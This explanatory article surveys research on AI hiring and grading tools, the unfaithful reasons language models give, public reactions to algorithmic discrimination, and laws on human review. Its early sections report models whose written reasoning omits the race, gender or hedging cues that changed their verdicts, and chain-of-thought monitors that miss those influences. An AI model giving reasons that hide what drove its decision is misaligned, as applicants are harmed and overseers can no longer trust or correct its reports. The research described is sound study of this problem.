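A researcher can check whether a model's stated reasons omit a factor by making two copies of a résumé that differ only in that factor, such as the name. The model produces a verdict and reasons for each copy. If changing the name changes the verdict but the reasons never mention the name, the reasons are incomplete.

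*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4. The job was in IT at Meta, and the prompt described more than 200 applications for 20 interviews. The résumés differed only in name and pronouns.

| | Tamika Williams (she/her) | Todd Baker (he/him) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Interview | Reject |
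| About 20 years' experience | A strength | A strength |
| Government and military background | A concern, but "the core IT skills are transferable" | Counts against him |
| Presentation of the résumé | Could be more polished, but worth an interview | "Outdated", and counts against him |
| Race or gender | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A recruiter who checked either explanation would find little to correct, because both use mostly the same facts and differ in how much weight each fact gets.

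One pair proves little, however. This one changed race and gender together, and a model can give different verdicts on the same résumé by chance. Researchers therefore run many pairs and count the verdicts that flip in each direction:

effect of the name = (flips favouring the first name − flips favouring the second) / number of résumés.

Suppose the verdict flips for 140 of 1,000 résumés when the name is changed, 90 times in favour of the first name and 50 times in favour of the second. The effect is 4 percentage points. If the name made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. But as many as 100 of the 140 flips could still be due to chance, and if a flip was due to chance, an explanation that doesn't mention the name is not incomplete for that reason.

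### From multiple-choice questions to hiring

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that models can write out a chain of thought (their reasoning) before they answer and still not give their real reasons. In one test, the correct answer to every worked example was in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), both the order of the answers and demographic details influenced the models without appearing in their reasoning.

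Karvonen and Marks brought the test closer to real hiring. All their prompts instructed the models not to discriminate, and this seemed to work when the prompts included little information about the employer. When they added the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the models to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The bias remained when they removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

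Asking leading commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for references to race or gender, had another model read it too, and found none. They then checked the reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's verdict had changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and again found no such references. Some of those changes may have been chance, but interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates, so chance can't explain them all.

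Karvonen and Marks also tested the cause more directly. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they found patterns in those numbers that corresponded to race and gender. When they neutralised the patterns in four open models, the bias fell below 2.5 points. This also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. These results are good evidence that race and gender, rather than some accidental feature of the names, influenced the verdicts.

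### Tests from 2026

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for factors that models leave out of their stated reasons. The software proposes a factor, creates matched pairs and counts the flips. It reports an unstated bias if the flips are significantly uneven and the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of them.

They tested seven models, all from 2025, on 1,336 combinations of a résumé and a job description. Five models had an unstated bias in favour of women and five in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names, typically of 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't list Spanish as a requirement. But some influences did appear in the reasoning, such as how close the candidate lived to the job.

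The models differed in how much they disclosed. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in only 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. The higher rate doesn't show that Grok's reasons are faithful, because the test counts a factor as disclosed even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. A model could write that race is irrelevant and still pass, even if race affected its verdict.

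Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested seven models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, on rating CVs and essays. They added irrelevant details, such as that the essay was by the grader's boss, and kept those that clearly shifted the ratings. They then told another model what to look for and had it read the tested models' reasoning. It found signs of the influence in 83% of the essay-grading cases but only 46% of the hiring cases. A recruiter who doesn't know what to look for would probably find fewer.

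When the prompt also told the models to focus on the substance, these figures fell to 69% for essays and 9% for hiring, partly because some models mentioned the detail and then dismissed it. The percentages cover only details that still shifted the ratings, so the instruction had not removed the influence in these cases. An employer that tells its tool to ignore irrelevant information may therefore get reasons that look better without getting a fair decision.

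*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models outside hiring, including the recent DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It gave the models information about a user's views and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged tailoring the answer to those views. Every model acknowledged this less often when it had to infer the views from material such as emails than when it had a direct summary. A name or club membership on a CV is also an indirect clue, so hiring tools may have the same problem.

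*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) is the newest matched-résumé experiment, but it tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male version of a résumé. The two versions also described the candidate differently, but in a smaller test without that difference, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. These cues rarely changed how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the written recommendation. However, the models wrote the recommendation separately from the salary estimate, so it was not an explanation of that estimate.

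The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task, so a reviewer can't correct for it with a rule of thumb. These studies leave little doubt that a model's written reasons can omit factors that influenced its decision, including in models from 2026. But none of them tested the leading companies' newest models, so it is unknown how often this happens in the best current hiring tools.

### Reasons that don't account for the score

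Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested how language models score interview answers that hedge with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". They prepared a hedged and a confident answer, with the same content, to each of 100 interview questions. Seven models gave the confident answers an average of 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% less. The abstract gives the reduction as 25.6%, apparently because it divides by the lower score.

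The models most often criticised interviews for lacking detail. They did so for 60 of the 66 hedged interviews that the researchers analysed, but also for 53 of the 66 confident ones, so this criticism explains little of the difference in scores. Other reasons differed more between the two groups. Llama 70B praised the clarity of 8 of 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least basic technical competence in 7 of the confident interviews but only 2 of the hedged ones.

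The comments on clarity are related to what the researchers changed. The comments on competence are more misleading, because the technical content was the same. The model may have treated hedging as a sign of ignorance. If so, perceived incompetence did lower the score, but the explanation left out what that perception was based on. A recruiter who read it would look for gaps in the candidate's knowledge and might never notice the hedging.

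Kharchenko and colleagues worry that this penalises women, who hedge more. But in the study of job interviews they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The experiment compared deliberately hedged answers with unhedged ones, so the average penalty for women would be much smaller than 20%. The models tested were also smaller than the leading ones.

A model can also identify the right problem but not give it enough weight in the score. *RealMath-Eval (2026)*, a study of models that grade mathematics, found that a model sometimes named the student's key error and still gave too high a score.

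Researchers can test whether a cited factor mattered by deleting it. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) had models rate teachers' feedback in transcripts of mathematics lessons on a scale from 1 to 7. Language models then listed the ten sentences that had supposedly influenced the rating most. Deleting these sentences lowered the average rating by 0.39 points for one model, Qwen3 235B, but by only 0.03 for another, Mistral Small. These averages may understate the influence of single sentences, because increases and decreases cancel out. Deleting random sentences made almost no difference for either model, so Qwen's list identified at least some sentences that mattered.

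Bueno and colleagues conclude that feature attribution is more faithful than the language models' own lists, but their evidence is mixed. They applied feature attribution to a different set of models, and deleting the ten sentences it selected changed the ratings by an average of 0.18 points, compared with 0.17 for the language models' lists. The two methods' selections overlapped by only one or two sentences out of ten, so a teacher who wanted to know what to improve could get quite different advice depending on the method.

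### Identical CVs with different scores

Sometimes facts about a candidate can't fully explain the score. Privacy International found that Manatal and Talenteria both gave identical CVs different scores. Talenteria, for example, gave one copy of a CV 5.5 and another 7.23. A summary might explain why a CV usually scores between 5 and 8, but to explain a particular 5.5, it would also have to include how much the score varies by chance.

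This variation also complicates the matched-pair test. Someone who tries each of two names once on such a platform could mistake a random difference for discrimination, or miss real discrimination because chance cancelled it out. Repeated runs with the same name show how much of the difference is noise.

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write generic CVs from the job descriptions. These scored higher than the human-written CVs even though they lacked the names of employers and universities. Wording that resembled the job descriptions may have raised the scores, but the two sets of CVs differed in too many ways to be sure, and the platforms' explanations were not detailed enough to identify the cause.

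### Fairwashing

All of these failures can happen without anyone being dishonest, but *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could also deliberately mislead people about an unacceptable model. The company keeps the model secret, searches for a simple set of rules that makes nearly the same decisions but looks fairer, and presents those rules as the explanation.

Such rules can be very accurate. To make the gap between two groups' acceptance rates disappear, they must depart from the model in at least this share of cases:

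gap in acceptance rates × smaller group's share of applicants.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are women, and the model accepts 50% of the men and 30% of the women. A set of rules that accepts 20 more women but otherwise copies the model would accept 50% of both groups. The rules would match 98% of the model's decisions, so an auditor who checked only the overall match would probably be satisfied. To find the problem, the auditor would have to notice that all 20 mismatches involved women.

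Post-hoc explanations, those constructed after a decision, generally have this weakness. Different explanations can fit the same decisions almost equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that an explanation is the true one. In the example, the company has to look for acceptable rules, but a language model can produce an acceptable reason without anyone intending to deceive, as happened with Tamika Williams and Todd Baker.

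### People rationalise too

Human graders' stated reasons may be no better. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) studied 400 gradings of 100 pupils' stories by ten expert tutors, who gave marks on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers reconstructed a score from these marks and passages, then removed parts of the explanation to see how the score changed. Removing an important criterion, such as description, lowered it by about 25% on average, while removing highlighted passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that tutors may have chosen the passages afterwards to justify their marks.

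But their formula largely guarantees this result. For each criterion, it averages the values of the highlighted passages, which all equal the tutor's mark as a share of the maximum. If a tutor gives 2 out of 6 and highlights four passages, each has a value of one-third, so removing one doesn't change the average. Talsania and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test what caused the grades.

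Better evidence for the reply exists elsewhere. Talsania and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't accurately report what drove their judgments. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Presumably few of those employers would have given the name as their reason.

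People also give unfaithful reasons, but such reasons can do more damage when they come from one widely used model. Suppose that recruiters' individual quirks raise or lower an applicant's chances with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the applicant applies to 25 employers whose quirks are unrelated, the average effect has a standard deviation of 1 point. If all 25 use the same model with a quirk of that size, the standard deviation stays at 5 points. Prejudices that most recruiters share don't cancel out either, so how a shared model compares with human recruiters depends on how much the recruiters' biases have in common.

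A widely used model can also give thousands of reviewers similar misleading reasons, so discussing them with a colleague may only make them seem more credible. *Bias in the Tails (2026)* examined nearly a million summaries that language models wrote of résumés with different names on them. Differences in how the summaries presented candidates carried over into later hiring judgements by language models. A human reviewer who reads the summary instead of the résumé could be influenced in the same way.

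On the other hand, a model is much easier to test than a person. A company can run thousands of matched pairs before it rejects anyone, whereas a manager who saw the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice. Vardi and Sedoc propose in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) checking whether a recommendation stays the same when the question is repeated, reworded or made more specific. Repeating the question would expose inconsistent scores like Talenteria's, but not a model that consistently marks down hedged answers. A reviewer who has only one application and one set of reasons can't run any of these tests, so the employer or the vendor has to.

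## Does an algorithm make a biased decision look fair?

The reasons given for a decision can change how people react to it, even if those reasons had no effect on the score. Suppose a company hires almost no women and explains that software ranked the applicants. Onlookers may be less angry than if a recruiter had done the ranking. The rejected women may be less likely to complain, and the manager may feel freer to approve the shortlist. There is fairly good evidence about onlookers, some about the people judged, and very little about managers.

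A decision has perceived legitimacy if people accept it as properly made, even when they dislike the result, and justified legitimacy if they have good reason to accept it. People who trust a biased tool may accept its decisions without good reason, and people who distrust a fair one may reject decisions they ought to accept.

### Onlookers are less angry at an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In most of them, participants read about a company that hired almost no women because female applicants got lower ratings. Some participants read that a recruiter had given the ratings, and others that an algorithm had.

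| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Participants | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screening discriminated against women | 230 | 89 | 80 |
| The screening was objective | 230 | 25 | 51 |
| The screener was prejudiced | 770 | 75 | 59 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 73 | 61 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 225 (all men) | 67 | 49 |

The difference in outrage is 0.42 standard deviations, so if one participant from each group were picked at random, the one who had read about the recruiter would be angrier about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. In the largest replication, with 1,503 people in the UK, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations, or about 57% of the time. In four smaller replications, on race, age and gender discrimination, the effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations.

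The first 240 participants in the main outrage study did not show a significant difference (p = 0.098), so the researchers registered a larger sample and continued the study. Extending a study makes a false positive more likely, but the final result is too strong for that to explain it, and all five replications were consistent with it.

Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry because they don't believe an algorithm is motivated by prejudice. To test this, they told some participants that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly. These participants were about as outraged as those who read about a human recruiter (5.83 and 5.85 on a scale from 1 to 7). Outrage was 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the firm and 4.96 when the firm was known for treating women well. However, the sexist firm's reputation may have angered participants regardless of what the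 algorithm did.

In another study, which avoided this problem, the researchers described the same algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own. The humanlike description raised the algorithm's perceived prejudice by 13 points out of 100 but did not change outrage. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines, and that the two effects cancelled out. This is possible, but it means that perceived prejudice is at most part of the explanation.

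Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, asked whether people are more or less likely to see a disparity as biased when an algorithm produced it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), summarising research on this subject in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, write that people tend to consider algorithms fairer than humans because they think algorithms have no prejudices and apply the same rules to everyone.

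A rule can discriminate even when a machine applies it to everyone. Amazon built a CV-screening tool that marked down applications containing the names of women's colleges. Even if the tool had applied this rule with perfect consistency, the rule would have harmed almost only women. Amazon abandoned the tool and says it never used it.

Bigman and colleagues don't call the lower outrage irrational. Participants had some reason to rate software as less prejudiced, since it doesn't dislike women. The liability question was also about intentional discrimination, and participants had just read that such a lawsuit requires proof of intent. But the women in the story lost the same jobs either way. Someone who judges the decision by the harm it did, or by whether the company should have checked its screening, has no reason to be more lenient because software was involved.

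### Less anger is not the same as acceptance

These results don't show that people considered the algorithm's decisions fair. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, participants learned about the company's discrimination and then rated the fairness of its hiring. The average rating was 18 out of 100 when the algorithm made the decisions and 20 when the recruiter did, which is not a significant difference.

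The same study measured outrage at the company, once before participants learned about the discrimination and once after.

| Outrage at the company, from 0 to 100 | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| After learning of it | 60 | 65 |

Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but it started higher because some people objected to automated screening itself, so the company was no better off in the end. In another study, participants compared two discriminating companies and judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). They also gave a company less credit when an algorithm rather than a recruiter had improved its gender balance.

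Anger may also matter less than what people want the company to do. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, who were somewhat less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. But they were about as likely to want the company to apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. The gap in outrage was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, so it isn't simply due to a lack of technical knowledge.

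Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) looked at action more directly in *When AI is sexist*. Participants in Türkiye and the United States read an invented news report about discrimination against women by AI systems or by human experts, or a report on an unrelated topic. They considered discrimination by AI less threatening to women than discrimination by experts, but were just as willing to support women's equal treatment after reading about it. The Turkish study measured this willingness by asking about donations, protests and petitions. The result is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter for action, because reading about human discrimination didn't make people more willing to act than reading the unrelated report did. The reports about discrimination may have been too short to change anyone's plans.

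Some onlookers judge algorithms more harshly than they judge people. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants predictions of whether loan applicants would repay. The predictions were identical, but some participants thought they came from a human analyst and others from a statistical model. Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair, and the difference tended to grow when the errors were biased against women. They rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model.

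This contradicts the idea that an algorithm generally makes a biased decision look fair. It fits more easily with the findings on outrage, since people can think a process is unfair without being angry at anyone. The set-ups also differed. Mok and colleagues' participants judged individual cases and saw the model make mistakes, whereas Bigman and colleagues' participants read a summary of discrimination that an audit had already established. An algorithm may protect a company's reputation more when people never see the algorithm's individual errors.

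None of these comparisons covers a human reviewer who approves an algorithm's recommendation. In Bigman and colleagues' main story, a committee of executives made the final choice from the highest-rated applications, but the researchers didn't ask how much blame the committee deserved. The study can't show whether onlookers would blame the reviewer, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone suggests, or excuse both the reviewer and the tool.

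### When people learn about past discrimination

Lima and colleagues tested whether people trust a biased algorithm less if they know how employers have treated minorities in the past. In the study, 716 Americans read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. Half first read two paragraphs about the history of racial discrimination in hiring. Some participants also learned that the algorithm had been trained on past human decisions, or that it could repeat the biases in them.

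The history had no effect on average because it moved two groups' ratings in opposite directions. The table gives the estimated fairness ratings of the scores, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Participants | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All others | −1.56 | −1.17 |

White participants became more critical of the algorithm, while the others became less critical and less in favor of banning it. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice can make even a discriminatory algorithm look like the better option. Their paper also reports that the other participants trusted the algorithm more, but that increase could be due to chance (0.19 points, with a standard error of 0.16).

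Only 127 of the 344 people in the second group were Black, so most did not belong to the group that the algorithm harmed. Lima and colleagues report consistent results with finer racial categories, though these contain few people. The history made the algorithm's bias look less bad to some people, but both groups still considered the algorithm unfair.

Explaining how the algorithm learned made participants more likely to believe that algorithms repeat human biases, but it hardly changed how harshly they judged this one. Employers and regulators therefore can't assume that a general explanation of machine learning will make people more critical of a biased tool.

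Judgments of fairness also depend on whom people think of as disadvantaged. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) looked at "affirmative" algorithms, which favour a disadvantaged group to make up for injustice. Liberals and racial minorities rated them as positively as fair algorithms, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. So the same adjustment to a hiring tool can make it seem more legitimate to some people and less so to others.

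### Why a woman might choose the algorithm

People who expect a human evaluator to be prejudiced may prefer to have an algorithm evaluate their own application. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) asked participants to choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator, and varied whether the human was a man or a woman. In the first study, unemployed people chose which would assess their chances of finding work, and were told they could earn a small bonus for a good assessment. In the second, participants imagined applying for their dream job. The table shows how many chose the algorithm.

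| Participants | If the human was a man | If the human was a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 76 unemployed women | 66% | 39% |
| 164 women imagining an application | 46% | 25% |
| 42 unemployed men | 60% | 71% |
| 226 men imagining an application | 26% | 36% |

Women were clearly more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man. In the second study, the first batch of participants had shown a smaller, non-significant difference, and the researchers recruited 200 more. But a third study, about promotion within a company, also found that women favoured the algorithm more when the alternative was a man, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0498).

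Pethig and Kroenung explain this by women's experience of discrimination. That is plausible, but men also chose the algorithm somewhat more often when the alternative was a woman. For the imagined application, the published estimates of the effect are 21 percentage points for women and 10 for men, and the difference has a standard error of about 10 points. So it is unclear whether women react more strongly than men, or whether everyone is a little wary of an evaluator of the other sex. The evidence that women saw the algorithm as more objective than a man is also borderline (p = 0.06).

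The researchers told participants to pick whichever option they thought would give them the best chance. Choosing the algorithm therefore shows that a woman expected to do better with it, not that she accepted its verdict as legitimate. Her expectation may also be wrong. The first study used questions from Austria's public employment service, whose own algorithm predicted lower chances for unemployed women than for men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose that algorithm to avoid a prejudiced man would have been scored lower for being a woman.

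### Why applicants still call algorithms unfair

Most people still prefer a human, and only 33% of all participants in Pethig and Kroenung's second study chose the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues cite earlier research by Newman and colleagues in which people considered hiring decisions less fair when algorithms made them than when humans did. In experiments with simulated digital interviews, algorithms also lowered fairness ratings overall, but applicants who had experienced discrimination viewed algorithms more favourably than other applicants did.

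Some workers suspect discrimination even from an algorithm that doesn't know their race or gender. Ruebeck (2025), in *Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, registered an experiment with people hired for online work who could get either of two tasks, one easier and worse paid than the other. The experiment compared three ways of assigning the tasks: by a manager who knew the workers' race and gender, by a manager who didn't, or by an algorithm that used only their quiz score and education.

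The experiment measured perceived discrimination partly by asking workers how many stars they would have needed on the quiz to get the better task, and how many a similar worker of another race or gender would have needed. A woman who answers eight for herself and six for a similar man believes she needed two more stars than he did. Comparing the two answers can reveal a suspicion that a worker would hesitate to state outright. Workers also answered direct questions about discrimination.

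The plan for a follow-up study indicates that some workers did perceive discrimination by the algorithm. The follow-up was meant to find out whether they had misunderstood how it worked or had realised that a tool can discriminate without using race or gender. The second concern would be reasonable, because education, for example, can reflect unequal opportunities. Applicants may therefore doubt, perhaps rightly, that a tool is fair even when an employer removes names from its input.

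These findings are compatible because they depend on what people compare the algorithm with. Suppose a woman rates the fairness she expects at 6 out of 10 from a female recruiter, 4 from an algorithm and 3 from a male recruiter. She will say algorithms are less fair than people on average, since the two recruiters average 4.5. But she will choose the algorithm over the man. If it then rejects her because of her gender, she may be less angry than if he had, because she doesn't think it despises her.

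People may dislike the idea that software will reduce them to a few numbers before a decision is made, but after they learn of discrimination, they think more about who meant to do it. Bigman and colleagues' study of outrage at the company found both reactions in the same participants.

It is also less clear how rejected applicants would react, because most of Bigman and colleagues' participants were only reading about other people's jobs. In the large UK replication, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated against women than when a person had, but for women the difference was smaller and borderline (p = 0.052). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. If the result holds up, using an algorithm reduces outrage less among the people it discriminates against than among others.

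### Does a ready reason make managers more willing to discriminate?

A manager who wants to favour one group may hold back because others would disapprove. A reason from a machine could reduce that disapproval. In an invented example, a manager expects disapproval if a biased choice looks like his own, so he would discriminate only if he gained more than 10 units of benefit. In Bigman and colleagues' main study, participants rated the algorithm about a fifth less prejudiced than the recruiter. If disapproval fell by the same proportion, he would discriminate whenever he gained more than 8 units.

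This works only if the manager expects onlookers to attribute the decision to the algorithm, even though he approved it. It also affects only managers who were already tempted to discriminate and whose gain lies between 8 and 10. Those with no wish to discriminate have no use for an excuse, and those with a strong wish would discriminate without one.

In *Extreme justifications fuel polarization*, Buschinger, Eyting and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people's reasons make discrimination more likely, though in politics rather than hiring. American Democrats and Republicans decided how to divide $10 between two strangers, one from each party. They could split it equally or give it all to the supporter of their own party.

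Before deciding, most participants saw what ten supporters of their own party had done. Some also saw either a moderate or an extreme reason from one person who had given nothing to the other side. In the moderate version, the person agreed more with their own party's values, and in the extreme version, they called the other party "a cancer to this country". The researchers wrote both statements in advance, and neither involved AI.

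| Reason shown | Gave everything to their own side |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Moderate | 53.3% |
| Extreme | 60.6% |

The extreme reason raised discrimination by 8 percentage points compared with the moderate one (p = 0.001) and by 5 points compared with no reason, though the second difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). The increase was larger when most of the ten others had also discriminated, but the evidence that their behavior affected it is weak.

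The moderate reason is more relevant to hiring, because a tool's summary is usually polite and sounds reasonable. The moderate reason had no significant effect, and the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about 2 percentage points. If people mainly wanted a respectable excuse, it should have worked better than the offensive reason.

But these participants had little need to justify their choices, which were anonymous. Most had also read that the people they were shown would never see their decision. In one version, participants learned that a later participant would see their choice, but this made no clear difference, perhaps because a stranger's opinion of a cartoon avatar doesn't matter much. A manager, by contrast, has to answer to colleagues and possibly a tribunal. Anyone could also think of a general statement about values alone, whereas a tool can supply a specific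 reason for rejecting each candidate.

Seeing the extreme reason also made participants more likely to agree with it. When they ticked all the statements they agreed with, 13% of those who had seen no reason ticked the extreme one, and seeing it raised this share by 5.6 percentage points. It didn't make them think that others found the reason more acceptable. So people can adopt a reason they have just read without believing that it is respectable, which is a different process from using it as an excuse.

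Onlookers' tolerance may affect how people behave. Buschinger and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, in which people were less likely to punish xenophobic acts they saw as common and tolerated. If a widely used tool makes lopsided shortlists look normal, managers may face less criticism for them. The 2020 study didn't involve machine-written reasons either.

The hiring experiments provide little direct evidence on whether an algorithm can excuse a biased decision. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed biased recommendations but received no written reasons for them. The Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts gave no sign that an algorithm is a better excuse than a human expert.

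No experiment has yet randomly varied machine-written reasons for a biased decision and measured both what managers decide and whether other people accept it. Managers could choose between equally qualified candidates after seeing no advice, a biased recommendation, or the same recommendation with reasons written by a language model. Another group could see the same reasons under a colleague's name, to test whether it matters that a machine supplied them.

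Other participants, including some from the disfavoured group, would then read the decisions and say whether they thought them fair and whether they would appeal. With about 230 readers in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in Bigman and colleagues' UK sample. The researchers could also tell half of the managers that colleagues would see their choice along with the tool's reasons. If managers use the reasons as an excuse, the reasons should affect these managers more than those who decide in private. That difference should be much smaller if the reasons persuade them.

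## What the law accepts as human review and as a reason

Legislators and courts have had to decide when a person's involvement in a decision counts and what an employer or school must explain. Under EU law, UK law and California's privacy rules, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person really reviews the case before the decision is made. Colorado's rules apply whenever a tool influenced the decision, and the rejected person can then ask for a real review by a person. American discrimination law mostly concerns who was selected and why, whether or not a person was involved.

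### The EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

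The word "solely" seems to let an employer escape the rule by having someone click a button. The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data, so someone who routinely applies the software's output doesn't count. But the regulators also accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated sifting to produce a shortlist.

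In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as making a decision.

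It is less clear how the SCHUFA ruling applies to hiring, because SCHUFA was a separate company that scored people for many lenders, whereas a recruitment platform often processes applications on the employer's behalf. Still, the ruling makes it harder to argue that a score is only advice when the people who receive it nearly always follow it.

The GDPR also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims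 that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Researchers also test whether a stated reason is faithful by changing the data and seeing what happens. A summary like Talenteria's, which doesn't connect its criticisms to the score, would probably not be enough. But this right applies to automated decisions under Article 22, so an employer generally doesn't owe this explanation if its reviewers really make the decisions.

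The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools that filter job applications, evaluate workers, decide admissions or assess what students have learned. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, which it names explicitly. Article 26 requires employers and schools to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The experiment with Greek teachers suggests that awareness alone gives weak protection against the bias.

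Some tools used after a person has finished judging can fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher's finished marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern. A tool that suggests a mark before the teacher decides would normally be high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amending law took effect six days before the original start date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

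Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it covers decisions a person made using a high-risk system's output. Article 86 is not in the chapter whose duties Cuatrecasas describes as postponed, but that chapter contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful that a rejected applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

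In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of personal characteristics. The manager in the ICO's example, who glances at the red candidates before rejecting them, is not meaningfully involved.

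Failing the British test for human review has milder consequences than failing the EU's. A British employer can generally automate rejections if it has a lawful basis and avoids sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which remain under stricter limits. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

### New York City and California

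New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

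If an employer gives the tool's score, the CV and an interview equal weight, the tool falls outside the law because its score doesn't outweigh either of the others. The score will still often decide between two close candidates. An employer with no fixed weights can describe the score as one factor among several. The definition therefore depends on the score's intended weight, whereas experiments such as Wilson and colleagues' measure its actual influence on people. The law also doesn't entitle a rejected candidate to individual reasons.

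California's privacy regulations apply a stricter test. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover tools that make significant decisions without human involvement, and employers must comply from 1 January 2027. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the score and the tool's summary would fail the second requirement.

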